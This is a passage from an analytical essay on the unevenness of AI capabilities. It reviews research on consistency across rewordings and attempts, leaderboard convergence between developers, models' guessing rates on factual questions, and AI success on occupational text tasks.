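Some rows are weaker measures than others. The last two columns use different tests for picture puzzles, and in 2026 models still did worse on some other visual tasks. The software row is also a poor guide to ordinary adults, most of whom can't program. But these problems are far too small to explain the differences in the last column.

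### The verdict for 2020 to 2023

The gap between text and everything else widened between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Models improved at reading, mathematics and software while their vision stayed at or near zero. Because the weaker domain did not improve, the gap grew on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. This conclusion depends on counting a text-only model's inability to see as a failure.

Capabilities probably became more even across text domains. GPT-3 could write news articles that passed as human-written but could not reliably multiply, and by 2023 GPT-4 had narrowed that gap. The evidence is thin because nobody gave both models the same tests, with human baselines, across many domains.

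### The verdict for 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, the gaps between domains have changed differently above and below the level of an ordinary adult. Below that level, many have narrowed. Models went from barely handling picture puzzles, speech or a computer mouse to reaching or approaching ordinary human performance within about two years.

Above that level, the gap between checkable work and judgement has very probably widened. Models went from school mathematics to problems that had defeated experts for decades. Random guessing scores 50% on *TASTE*, so models in 2023 could hardly have done much worse than the newest ones do now. Judgement of that kind has therefore barely improved while models' mathematical ability has improved enormously, which is divergence on any reasonable scale. METR's evaluation-design task is a partial exception, because models improved from "clearly below" a bar to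 just above it.

The gap between the strongest and weakest domains has grown since 2024, because mathematics and software have improved quickly while performance on household chores and long-term memory remains below that of an ordinary adult. A measure that weights many everyday abilities equally can still show little change, as Hendrycks and colleagues' scores do when memory storage is excluded. The gap between the fastest and slowest rates of improvement has probably grown too, but the evidence is weaker, because METR has precise doubling times for software and nobody has a comparable series for judgement, management or physical work.

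## Whether models grow more consistent from one question to the next

Comparisons between domains rely on average scores, which don't show which questions a model gets wrong. The three invented models below all average 60% on the same five questions. Each entry is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, independently for each attempt and each rewording.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
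|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest for people) | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 (hardest for people) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| All four attempts succeed | 60% | 60% | 13% |

Models A and B each give the same result every time, but only A fails where a person would expect it to. Model C might fail any question on any attempt.

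In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measure how well the difficulty of a question for humans predicts a model's errors. They call this difficulty concordance and base it on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality. A model gets a perfect score if its success rate drops in a single step as questions get harder, but not if its success rate stays flat.

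Zhou and colleagues' measure, prompting stability, averages the probability that a right answer stays right when the prompt is reworded and the probability that a wrong answer stays wrong. The average is 100% for A and B. For C it is 50% (the average of 60% and 40%), the lowest possible value, which they rescale to 0. The rescaled score equals the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from the questions rather than the wording, so it doesn't automatically rise when a model becomes more accurate.

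For repeated attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If a model succeeds on c of n attempts, researchers estimate pass^k as

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With five successes in six attempts, pass^4 is 5/15, or one third, although pass@4 is 100%.

### Easy questions up to 2023

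Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, the geography of cities, science from basic to graduate level, and practical tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 natural phrasings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total. The researchers rated difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people survey participants thought would fail.

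Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They failed more often on questions that people considered hard than on easy ones, but there was almost never a range of easy questions on which they could be trusted. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, although in science it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

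Models' answers became more stable when questions were reworded, especially in the GPT family. The main drawback was that newer models rarely declined to answer, and GPT-4 almost never did. They gave wrong answers to many of the questions that older models would have declined. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions.

"Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore refers mostly to errors that users don't expect or notice. Difficulty concordance may also have fallen partly because models improved, since a weak model that fails all but the easiest questions can look very predictable. The study included no models that reason at length before answering.

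### Reasoning models

Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* introduced SIMPLE, a set of 225 questions that at least 10% of high-school students should be able to answer with pen, paper and an hour, though most are easier than that. In one, a man has to take a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river in a boat that can carry him and all three. One trip is enough, but two reasoning models gave the usual solution with several crossings.

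Salesforce ran the best OpenAI model of each period, from GPT-4 to o3-mini, on SIMPLE and found an improvement of about 30% when reasoning models arrived. Salesforce suggests that these models can check their work before answering. On a reversed riddle about Thanksgiving and Christmas, o3-mini failed after 34 seconds of reasoning but succeeded after 49 seconds at a higher effort setting. But SIMPLE measures average accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show whether a model that answers correctly once will do so again. The benchmark's 10% rule also allows questions that most students would fail.

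*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found similar failures on trivial versions of famous puzzles and on easy problems that had only been made longer. Its explanations include statistical shortcuts and mistakes in intermediate steps.

A small experiment shows how such shortcuts can arise. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT-style model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards, but when given a board one move from completion, it made several wrong moves and failed to solve it. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had seen almost no easy puzzles. For the same reason, a test on random boards would almost never reveal the problem.

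The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). They wrote 136 groups of four closely related prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had solved the original prompt in each group. The researchers gave 18 models six attempts at every prompt, without tools, and estimated how often a model would succeed on all 16 attempts if it tried each prompt in a group four times.

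| Model, at its highest effort tested | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Both newer models are more consistent. The chance of failing a prompt four times in a row stayed at about 2% between the two Astra models, so the improvement seems to have come from prompts that the older model got right only some of the time. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures are on prompts it gets wrong every time.

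More reasoning helps with some kinds of question much more than others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for all 16 attempts rose by 42 points on mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3 points on vision. Across all 18 models, misreading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. About 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, as in the river puzzle. Mollick's remark that simple errors have faded therefore fits text better than images.

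How hard people found a task was a poor guide to these failures. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which models often got wrong. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Zhou and colleagues had found that difficulty for people predicted model errors well, but they compared questions within a domain. A person can apparently guess which of two sums a model is more likely to get wrong, but not whether it will make more errors on sums than on pictures.

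The scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the comparison between newer models is fairer.

### A model of gaps in knowledge

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) offers an economist's explanation of why local failures persist as models improve. He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer follows a random walk along the line, so nearby tasks usually have similar answers, but even a small step can change the answer. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between the nearest known points on either side.

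For a task at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

The error is zero at each known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. In a gap of length L, its maximum is L/4 and its average is L/6.

Known points fall at random with density λ, so the average gap between them is 1/λ. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, twice the average gap, and the average error is 1/(3λ).

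Users may therefore run into more failures than a benchmark suggests if the benchmark weights every gap equally or includes too many questions from areas the model covers well. A benchmark with the same mix of tasks that users bring would not have this bias.

In this model, scaling means increasing λ. Doubling λ halves the average gap and the average error. It also halves the standard deviation of the gaps, so the unevenness halves in absolute terms but doesn't change relative to the average gap. The standard deviation still equals the average, and a gap five times the average is as common as before. The bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the long ones are still four times as long as the short ones.

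Much the same can happen with ordinary success rates. Suppose a model fails one question 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and a better model halves both rates. Average accuracy rises from 89% to 94.5%, and the gap between the questions falls from 18 points to 9. But the better model is still ten times as likely to fail the first question as the second, and the gap in log-odds barely changes, from 2.5 to 2.4.

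The result depends on new knowledge arriving at random. Developers would make coverage more regular if they filled the longest gaps first, and could make it less regular if they added more data on popular topics. Failures can also almost disappear while relative unevenness stays constant. Suppose answers are good enough in any gap up to a fixed length, and the average gap starts at that length. About 74% of tasks then fall in gaps that are too long. Doubling the density of known points three times cuts this share to 41%, then 9%, then 0.3%. Someone who needs greater precision would wait longer for the same reduction.

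### Unevenness among scientific fields

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) looked for local unevenness in open-ended work. They gave 155 requests, such as proposing an experiment to detect a new force of nature, to 30 versions of 19 models. A model kept producing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas it had produced.

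Stronger models varied more from question to question, producing very long lists of ideas for some and short lists for others, while weak models produced few ideas every time. Performance also varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed-matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

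The scoring method could produce much of this pattern. If every new idea has the same chance of ending the list, the standard deviation of the list's length roughly equals its average. A model that averages 30 ideas would then vary three times as much as one that averages 10, even if it were equally creative on every question. The differences between fields are uncertain for the same reason. With about 17 questions in each of the nine fields, chance alone would typically shift a field's average by about a quarter. The study therefore gives good evidence that absolute spread grows with ability, but little evidence that relative spread does.

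### What accuracy does by itself

Percentage scores have the opposite problem, because consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%. At an average accuracy of 60%, pass^4 can range from 13% (if the model has a 60% chance of passing each question) to 60% (if it always passes some questions and always fails the others). At 99%, pass^4 must be between 96% and 99%.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using about six rewordings of each. The share of theorems that a model judged correctly in every wording ranged from 50% to 82% across models, a spread of 32 points. When they shuffled each model's right and wrong answers at random among the questions, the spread was 40 points. Differences in accuracy alone could therefore produce most of the differences in consistency.

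The same problem affects a widely noticed result about AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on research tasks and customer service, running every task five times. Its overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and well-judged confidence. This score improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the research tasks. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

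Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on that task. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The slow progress is a concern for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it doesn't show that newer models are less consistent than older ones of equal accuracy.

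### A test at equal accuracy

A fair test would compare an older and a newer model with the same average score on the same questions. The newer one could be a small model, or a large one run at low reasoning effort. Researchers would draw the questions at random from one domain rather than choose ones that models had failed. People would rate each question's difficulty and check that every rewording kept its meaning. ADeLe's ratings could help balance what the questions demand.

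Each model would then make several attempts at every wording. Researchers should use half of the attempts to match the models' accuracy and the other half to measure consistency, because a model that matched through luck would score lower on the other half. The newer model would be more consistent at the same accuracy if fewer of its failures were on easy questions, if more of its answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded, or if it had a higher pass^k. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several pairs of models, since small models may be inconsistent in ways that large ones aren't.

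Thomas and Thomas come close to this with 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did for 41.9%. Most of the models between these extremes were too close to rank. Nearly all of Haiku's errors recurred when the questions were repeated, so they weren't random. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still went wrong on 18.4% of the theorems it had judged correctly.

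However, the models weren't equally accurate, and a weaker model is more likely to have gotten the original true-or-false question right by guessing. Rewording a question can also easily change its meaning. The researchers audited 15 rewordings of one type and had to remove seven for this reason.

Kelly and colleagues ran many models at more than one effort level, so their results allow a rough comparison at equal accuracy. Four quite different models each average about 91%.

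| Model and effort | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, low | 91.3% | 95.2% | 86.3% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 91.0% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.1% |

Their scores for succeeding on all 16 attempts are within four points of each other, with margins of error of nearly eight points. Each score would be only 22% if every attempt had an independent 91% chance of success, so all four models' failures cluster on particular prompts. On these easy questions, accuracy seems to determine most of a model's consistency, whichever company made it. But all four models date from 2026, and nobody has run the same comparison with models released several years apart.

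## Whether developers' models are growing alike

Developers' models can be alike in overall level or in relative strengths, meaning what each does well or badly compared with its own average. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are close in level but have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives them general scores of 166 and 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. This contrast is much like the "Claudiness" that Burnham found.

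### Smaller gaps on a leaderboard of votes

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied both kinds of likeness in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They used data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

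The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. LM Arena has 28 question categories, and Raman and colleagues used the eight that were consistently available: coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

Models' overall scores moved much closer together between July 2024 and September 2026. The leader's gap over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding near the top doesn't come only from a few companies releasing more versions.

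Some of this could happen without developers becoming more equal in ability. When more models enter a ranking, the one in tenth place tends to be better. Votes between leading models also split more evenly if most questions are easy enough for all of them to answer well, much as percentage scores bunch together near a benchmark's maximum score.

Harder tests can widen the measured gap between the same models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes or plans to publish) grew from 3 points to 12. This shows that whether models are "nearly level" depends on what people ask them to do. Because the tests had changed, it doesn't show that the models themselves had become less alike.

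People's use of models has also spread out. Raman and colleagues measured this on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers, by calculating an "effective number" of developers:

effective number = 1/Σᵢ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of the service's text that developer i's models process. The effective number is 4 when four developers have equal shares, but 1.9 when one has 70% and the others have 10% each. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold.

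Raman and colleagues see this as encouraging for users who want to choose among models with different strengths. But use could also spread out if models were interchangeable and people chose by price.

### What each developer does relatively well

To compare strengths, Raman and colleagues took each developer's highest-rated model at each date and removed two things from its ratings, the developer's overall strength and the difficulty of each category:

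remainder = rating − developer's average − category's average + overall average

Suppose a developer averages 1,450 across the categories, and maths ratings are typically 20 points above the overall average. The developer's expected maths rating is 1,470. If its actual rating is 1,485, the remainder is +15, so the developer is relatively strong at maths.

Each developer then has eight remainders, one per category. Raman and colleagues compared these using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two developers have the same pattern of strengths, −1 if they have opposite patterns, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The average over all pairs was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they shuffled the developers at random within each category. They concluded there was little sign of a common profile.

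As with Krakauer's leftover scores, the subtraction makes that conclusion almost inevitable, because each category's remainders add up to zero across developers. If 20 developers had remainders of equal overall size, their average similarity would be −0.053 regardless of where each developer was strong. Even if all developers had identical profiles, chance errors in the ratings would leave small remainders much like the shuffled ones.

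Some remainders persist, which is the better evidence for distinct strengths. For 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder had the same sign in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were always relatively weak in English, and those of the Canadian company Cohere were relatively strong at creative writing throughout.

This is more than chance would produce. If the sign were a coin toss for each new top model, a developer with four top models would keep the same sign throughout in one case out of eight, or 13 out of 104. Many developers had more than four, which makes keeping the same sign even less likely. Still, most strengths did not last, since the other 75 combinations changed sign at least once.

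Some developers' models also resembled each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong at creative writing and long conversations but weaker at coding and maths. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling longer queries, and weaker in English. IBM's and Microsoft's were relatively strong at maths.

The remainders first grew and then shrank, both among the 14 developers present in every quarter and among all developers. This is the study's best evidence that developers' relative strengths have recently become more alike, although the developers have not converged on a single profile.

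### Catching up, or returning to normal

Raman and colleagues also asked whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and related the improvement in each category to the old model's gap from the best rival:

improvement = usual improvement + β × gap

The "usual improvement" accounts for how much that developer normally gains in the category and how fast the whole category was improving that quarter. The estimate of β was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger than usual was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.71, and the estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

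Chance errors in the votes explain little of this. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too big and so does the next model's improvement. Raman and colleagues randomly split a set of 116,257 votes in half and calculated ratings from each half. Comparing the two sets of ratings gave a false catch-up coefficient of only about 0.1, and the main estimate already corrects for this error.

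But a real weakness can also be temporary. Suppose one model scores 10 points lower in maths than its developer's models usually do, because of a choice made in training. If the next model returns to the usual standard, the maths score will rise by 10 points more than normal, even if the developer never looked at its rivals.

Two further results support this explanation. When Raman and colleagues separated the gap into the developer's own rating and the best rival's, a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. When they compared categories within the same release, β rose to 0.95, meaning that a new model lost nearly all of its predecessor's unusual weaknesses. The analysis accounts for each developer's normal pattern, so lasting strengths and weaknesses can persist despite this apparent catching up.

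### Why competitors copy each other or specialise

The study's theoretical part models the leaderboard as a game in which each developer divides its investment among several capabilities. A developer's payoff is its weighted average chance of beating its rivals across categories, minus the cost of its investment. The category weights are the same for every developer. A "production function" describes how much capability a developer gets from a given investment.

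If two developers have the same production function, the game has a stable outcome in which they build identical models. They gain equally from a better coding score and need the same resources to achieve it, so the same plan is best for both. The outcome is nearly the same if their methods differ only slightly and the game is stable enough that small differences don't grow.

Developers that use different methods can end up specialising if each has a comparative advantage, meaning that it is relatively more efficient at something than its rival. Raman and colleagues work through a case with two developers and two equally weighted capabilities, labelled here as coding and writing. Developer A gets ln(1 + x) units of coding from an investment of x, but only a quarter as much writing. Developer B's returns are the reverse. Each unit of investment costs a developer the equivalent of 1/18 of a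 point of win rate, where 1 means winning every contest.

In one stable outcome, A invests one unit in coding and B invests one unit in writing. A's coding level is then ln 2, or 0.69, and B's is zero, so A wins σ(0.69), or two thirds, of the coding contests. A wins one third of the writing contests, and therefore half overall.

Neither developer can do better by changing its plan. If A invests slightly more in coding, its win rate rises by 1/18 per unit invested, which just covers the cost. If it starts investing in writing, its win rate rises by 1/36 per unit, half the cost. The same calculation applies to B, so neither invests in the other's field.

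If both developers were equally good at both capabilities, each would invest 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing, and their models would be identical. In this example, a developer specialises completely only if it is at most half as efficient in its weak field as in its strong one. If the difference were smaller, each developer would invest in both.

Different methods can still produce similar profiles. In another of the study's examples, two developers invest in entirely different inputs but end up with almost the same balance of capabilities, because 65% of the leaderboard's weight is on one capability and each developer has its own efficient way to improve that capability.

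The game also explains why overall levels might converge. Developers that are behind can catch up if each additional investment adds less than the last and they still have easy improvements to make. They may stay behind if a rival's methods remain better at every scale. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the patterns in their data, and developers' real goals are more complicated than winning votes.

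### What votes leave out

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but people can find a wrong answer persuasive, as the graders in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did. Voters also want different things, so a single rating can hide disagreement between groups of users.

Raman and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate leaderboards by rigging votes or strategically choosing which models to enter. For example, a developer that enters many versions and keeps the most popular one could look stronger than it is.

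The eight categories also cover only a small part of a capability profile. They overlap (a hard coding question in English can belong to three), and none is devoted to images, robots or long office projects. Elo ratings can't show whether a model is better at maths than at writing, because each category's scale has its own arbitrary zero.

### Six models with a similar shape

Prunty and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result in their August 2026 study of workplace tasks. They estimated the capabilities of three Google and three OpenAI models from the models' answers to 19,535 benchmark questions. They found that the models' capability profiles had a "remarkably similar" shape but differed in overall level.

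All six models were weak at reasoning about how objects and actions cause results, and at tracking things that are out of sight. Five were strongest at remembering facts. Averages across the eight capabilities ranged from 2.58 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a 2.7-fold difference. The stronger models were ahead mostly in planning and combining information, and much less so in language.

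Both findings can be true because Raman and colleagues subtract whatever all developers have in common, while Prunty and colleagues do not. The table applies this subtraction to two of Prunty and colleagues' profiles, using the averages of all six models.

| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o mini | Gemini remainder | GPT remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 6.25 | 5.73 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
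| Language | 5.03 | 4.93 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Combining information | 4.90 | 2.21 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Understanding people | 4.79 | 4.18 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Planning and simulation | 4.25 | 0.03 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Remembering events | 2.67 | 2.98 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning about causes and uses | 1.44 | 2.05 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Tracking unseen objects | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

How alike the models look depends on whether the comparison includes their shared strengths and weaknesses. The two original profiles have a correlation of 0.67, but what remains after removing the shared pattern has a similarity of −0.58. Across all 15 pairs of models, the average falls from 0.73 to −0.19.

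Differences between capabilities account for about 74% of the variation in the six profiles, differences between the models' overall levels account for 4%, and 21% is left over. Raman and colleagues use only the leftover variation to compare strengths.

Not all of the 74% reflects a shared profile, though. Prunty and colleagues defined the difficulty levels separately for each capability and don't assume that level 4 for memory is as hard as level 4 for understanding people. All six models might score low at tracking unseen objects partly because the levels for that capability are harder.

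However, Claude and Gemini models were both weak at visual tasks on Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' IQ tests, which compare scores with human averages, so at least some of the similarity in the models' strengths and weaknesses is real.

Prunty and colleagues' sample is too narrow to show whether developers' models are becoming more alike. It includes only two companies, several of the models are small or old, and the questions are mostly text-based. The study also describes each model only once, so it can't show change over time.

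### Guessing when they don't know

Leading models still differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and calculates a "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Scores range from 0% for a model that always declines to answer when it doesn't know to 100% for one that always answers anyway. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis.

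Artificial Analysis published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Intelligence Index 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | About 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 60 |
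| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 50 |

Astra, Opus and Carbon are within about three points of each other on the general index, but Astra guesses more than five times as often as Carbon. Argon guesses least, but it is a weaker model overall, which makes it a less useful comparison. The models also ran at different effort settings, so some of the gap between companies could come from how long each model reasoned.

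The models' index scores are also slightly closer than they would be based on their other abilities alone, because avoiding guesses counts for 5% of the index and gives Carbon a 2.4-point advantage over Astra.

A model with a high guessing rate can still know more. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. Combining these scores with the guessing rates implies that Opus answers about 65% of the questions correctly and Carbon about 59%, but that Opus gets about 17% wrong, compared with 5% for Carbon. Someone choosing between two chat answers might prefer the more knowledgeable model without noticing its invented facts.

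Part of this difference may come from what developers choose to reward. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to train models to attempt every question. In the leaderboard game, all developers have the same goal and differ only in how efficiently they pursue it. Real developers can also disagree about whether a model should guess, which could keep their models different even if they used the same methods.

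## How performance varies across occupations

Most occupations draw on several domains. A nurse, for example, writes notes, reads charts, calculates doses and lifts patients. Three large projects have tested AI on paid work, and their results differ widely because they cover different work and set different standards for success.

### Thousands of text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, on work from nearly every kind of job in the United States. The team, from the research group MIT FutureTech, used GPT-5 to turn entries from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do, into realistic assignments. Each assignment was about 150 words long and included all the necessary information. The models answered in up to 700 words.

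People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of 12,078 assignments, drawn from 6,648 O\*NET tasks. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers met this standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

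Mertens and colleagues then related success to the time a person would need:

P(success) = σ(α + β log₁₀ T)

Here T is the task's length in minutes and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The estimates of α and β are 1.02 and −0.27, which give a success rate of 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task. Near the average success rate, making a task ten times longer lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points.

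This slope is much shallower than the β of −1.08 that the team found when it fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software tasks. A tenfold increase in length cuts the odds of success by about two thirds on METR's tasks, but by only a quarter on these. Mistakes in workers' time estimates probably don't explain the difference, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks more often have one right answer. The long assignments may also have been easier than their stated times suggest, because 700 words rarely contain 17 hours of work.

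Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in time horizon, the length of task a model can do at a given success rate. The best models' time horizons therefore doubled every 2.7 months, which looks dramatic. The team prefers to report success rates, which rose from about 60% to just over 70% on 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

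### Mechanics above programmers

O\*NET groups occupations into job families, and success varied moderately among the 22 families in the study. The table shows some of them.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 920 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours | 665 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 5,235 |
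| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 5,680 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 6,510 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 5,755 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 600 |

The standard deviation across all 22 families is 5.5 points. Manual trades rank at the top and computing near the bottom, even though software is one of AI's strongest domains. The trades do well because the study includes only the written part of their work. Computing tasks were longer, but based on the fitted curve, length accounts for only about 4 of the 13 points between computing and repair. The models also couldn't run code or open files, which probably hurt them more in computing than elsewhere.

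Each family's own workers did the rating, so lawyers may have been stricter than mechanics. The legal figure also comes from only about 120 assignments, so its margin of error is at least four points. These problems make the ranking of families uncertain, but they matter less for measuring changes over time if the raters' standards stayed the same.

### A parallel shift

The paper's title contrasts two ways AI might improve. In a "crashing wave," AI quickly goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide," its success rates improve gradually on tasks of all lengths at once.

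Newer models appear to have improved about evenly across short and long tasks. The slope was −0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for models from 2025, so the newer curve is almost exactly the older one moved upwards. Larger models also beat smaller ones, but most of their advantage was on short tasks.

Short and long tasks gain the same amount in log-odds, so the gap between them on that scale stays the same. The rising tide is therefore not convergence. The table uses the trend that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the best models of each period.

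| | Spring 2024 | Summer 2025 | January 2030, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute task | 67% | 77% | 95% |
| 1,000-minute task | 52% | 64% | 92% |
| Gap in points | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The gap shrinks in percentage points only because success rates cannot exceed 100%. In 2030 the odds of failing the longer task would still be nearly twice the odds of failing the shorter one, as in 2024.

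The gap is steady partly because this version of the equation assumes a fixed slope. When the team let the slope change, it flattened by 0.027 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a steepening of 0.03 to a flattening of 0.09. Flattening by 0.09 a year would erase the difference between short and long tasks in about four years, so the data are compatible with some convergence.

Performance gaps between occupations could narrow or widen even if the gap between short and long tasks stayed the same. An appendix compares older and newer models by job family, using only tasks that both attempted. The newer models did better by a similar amount in all but a few families. The appendix gives no figure for the spread between families at either date, but the similar gains suggest that it stayed roughly steady.

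Mertens and colleagues also project that by 2030 the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work. They regard these figures as upper bounds because growth in computing power may slow. Their newest models date from August 2025, so the study can't show whether the models of 2026 followed the trend.

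### The work that the study leaves out

The study covers only part of the labour market. Before collecting answers, the researchers had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could save at least 10% of the time on each of 18,786 O\*NET tasks, and they dropped the 37% that fell short of that threshold. GPT-5 then checked that each assignment needed only a written answer and no outside information.

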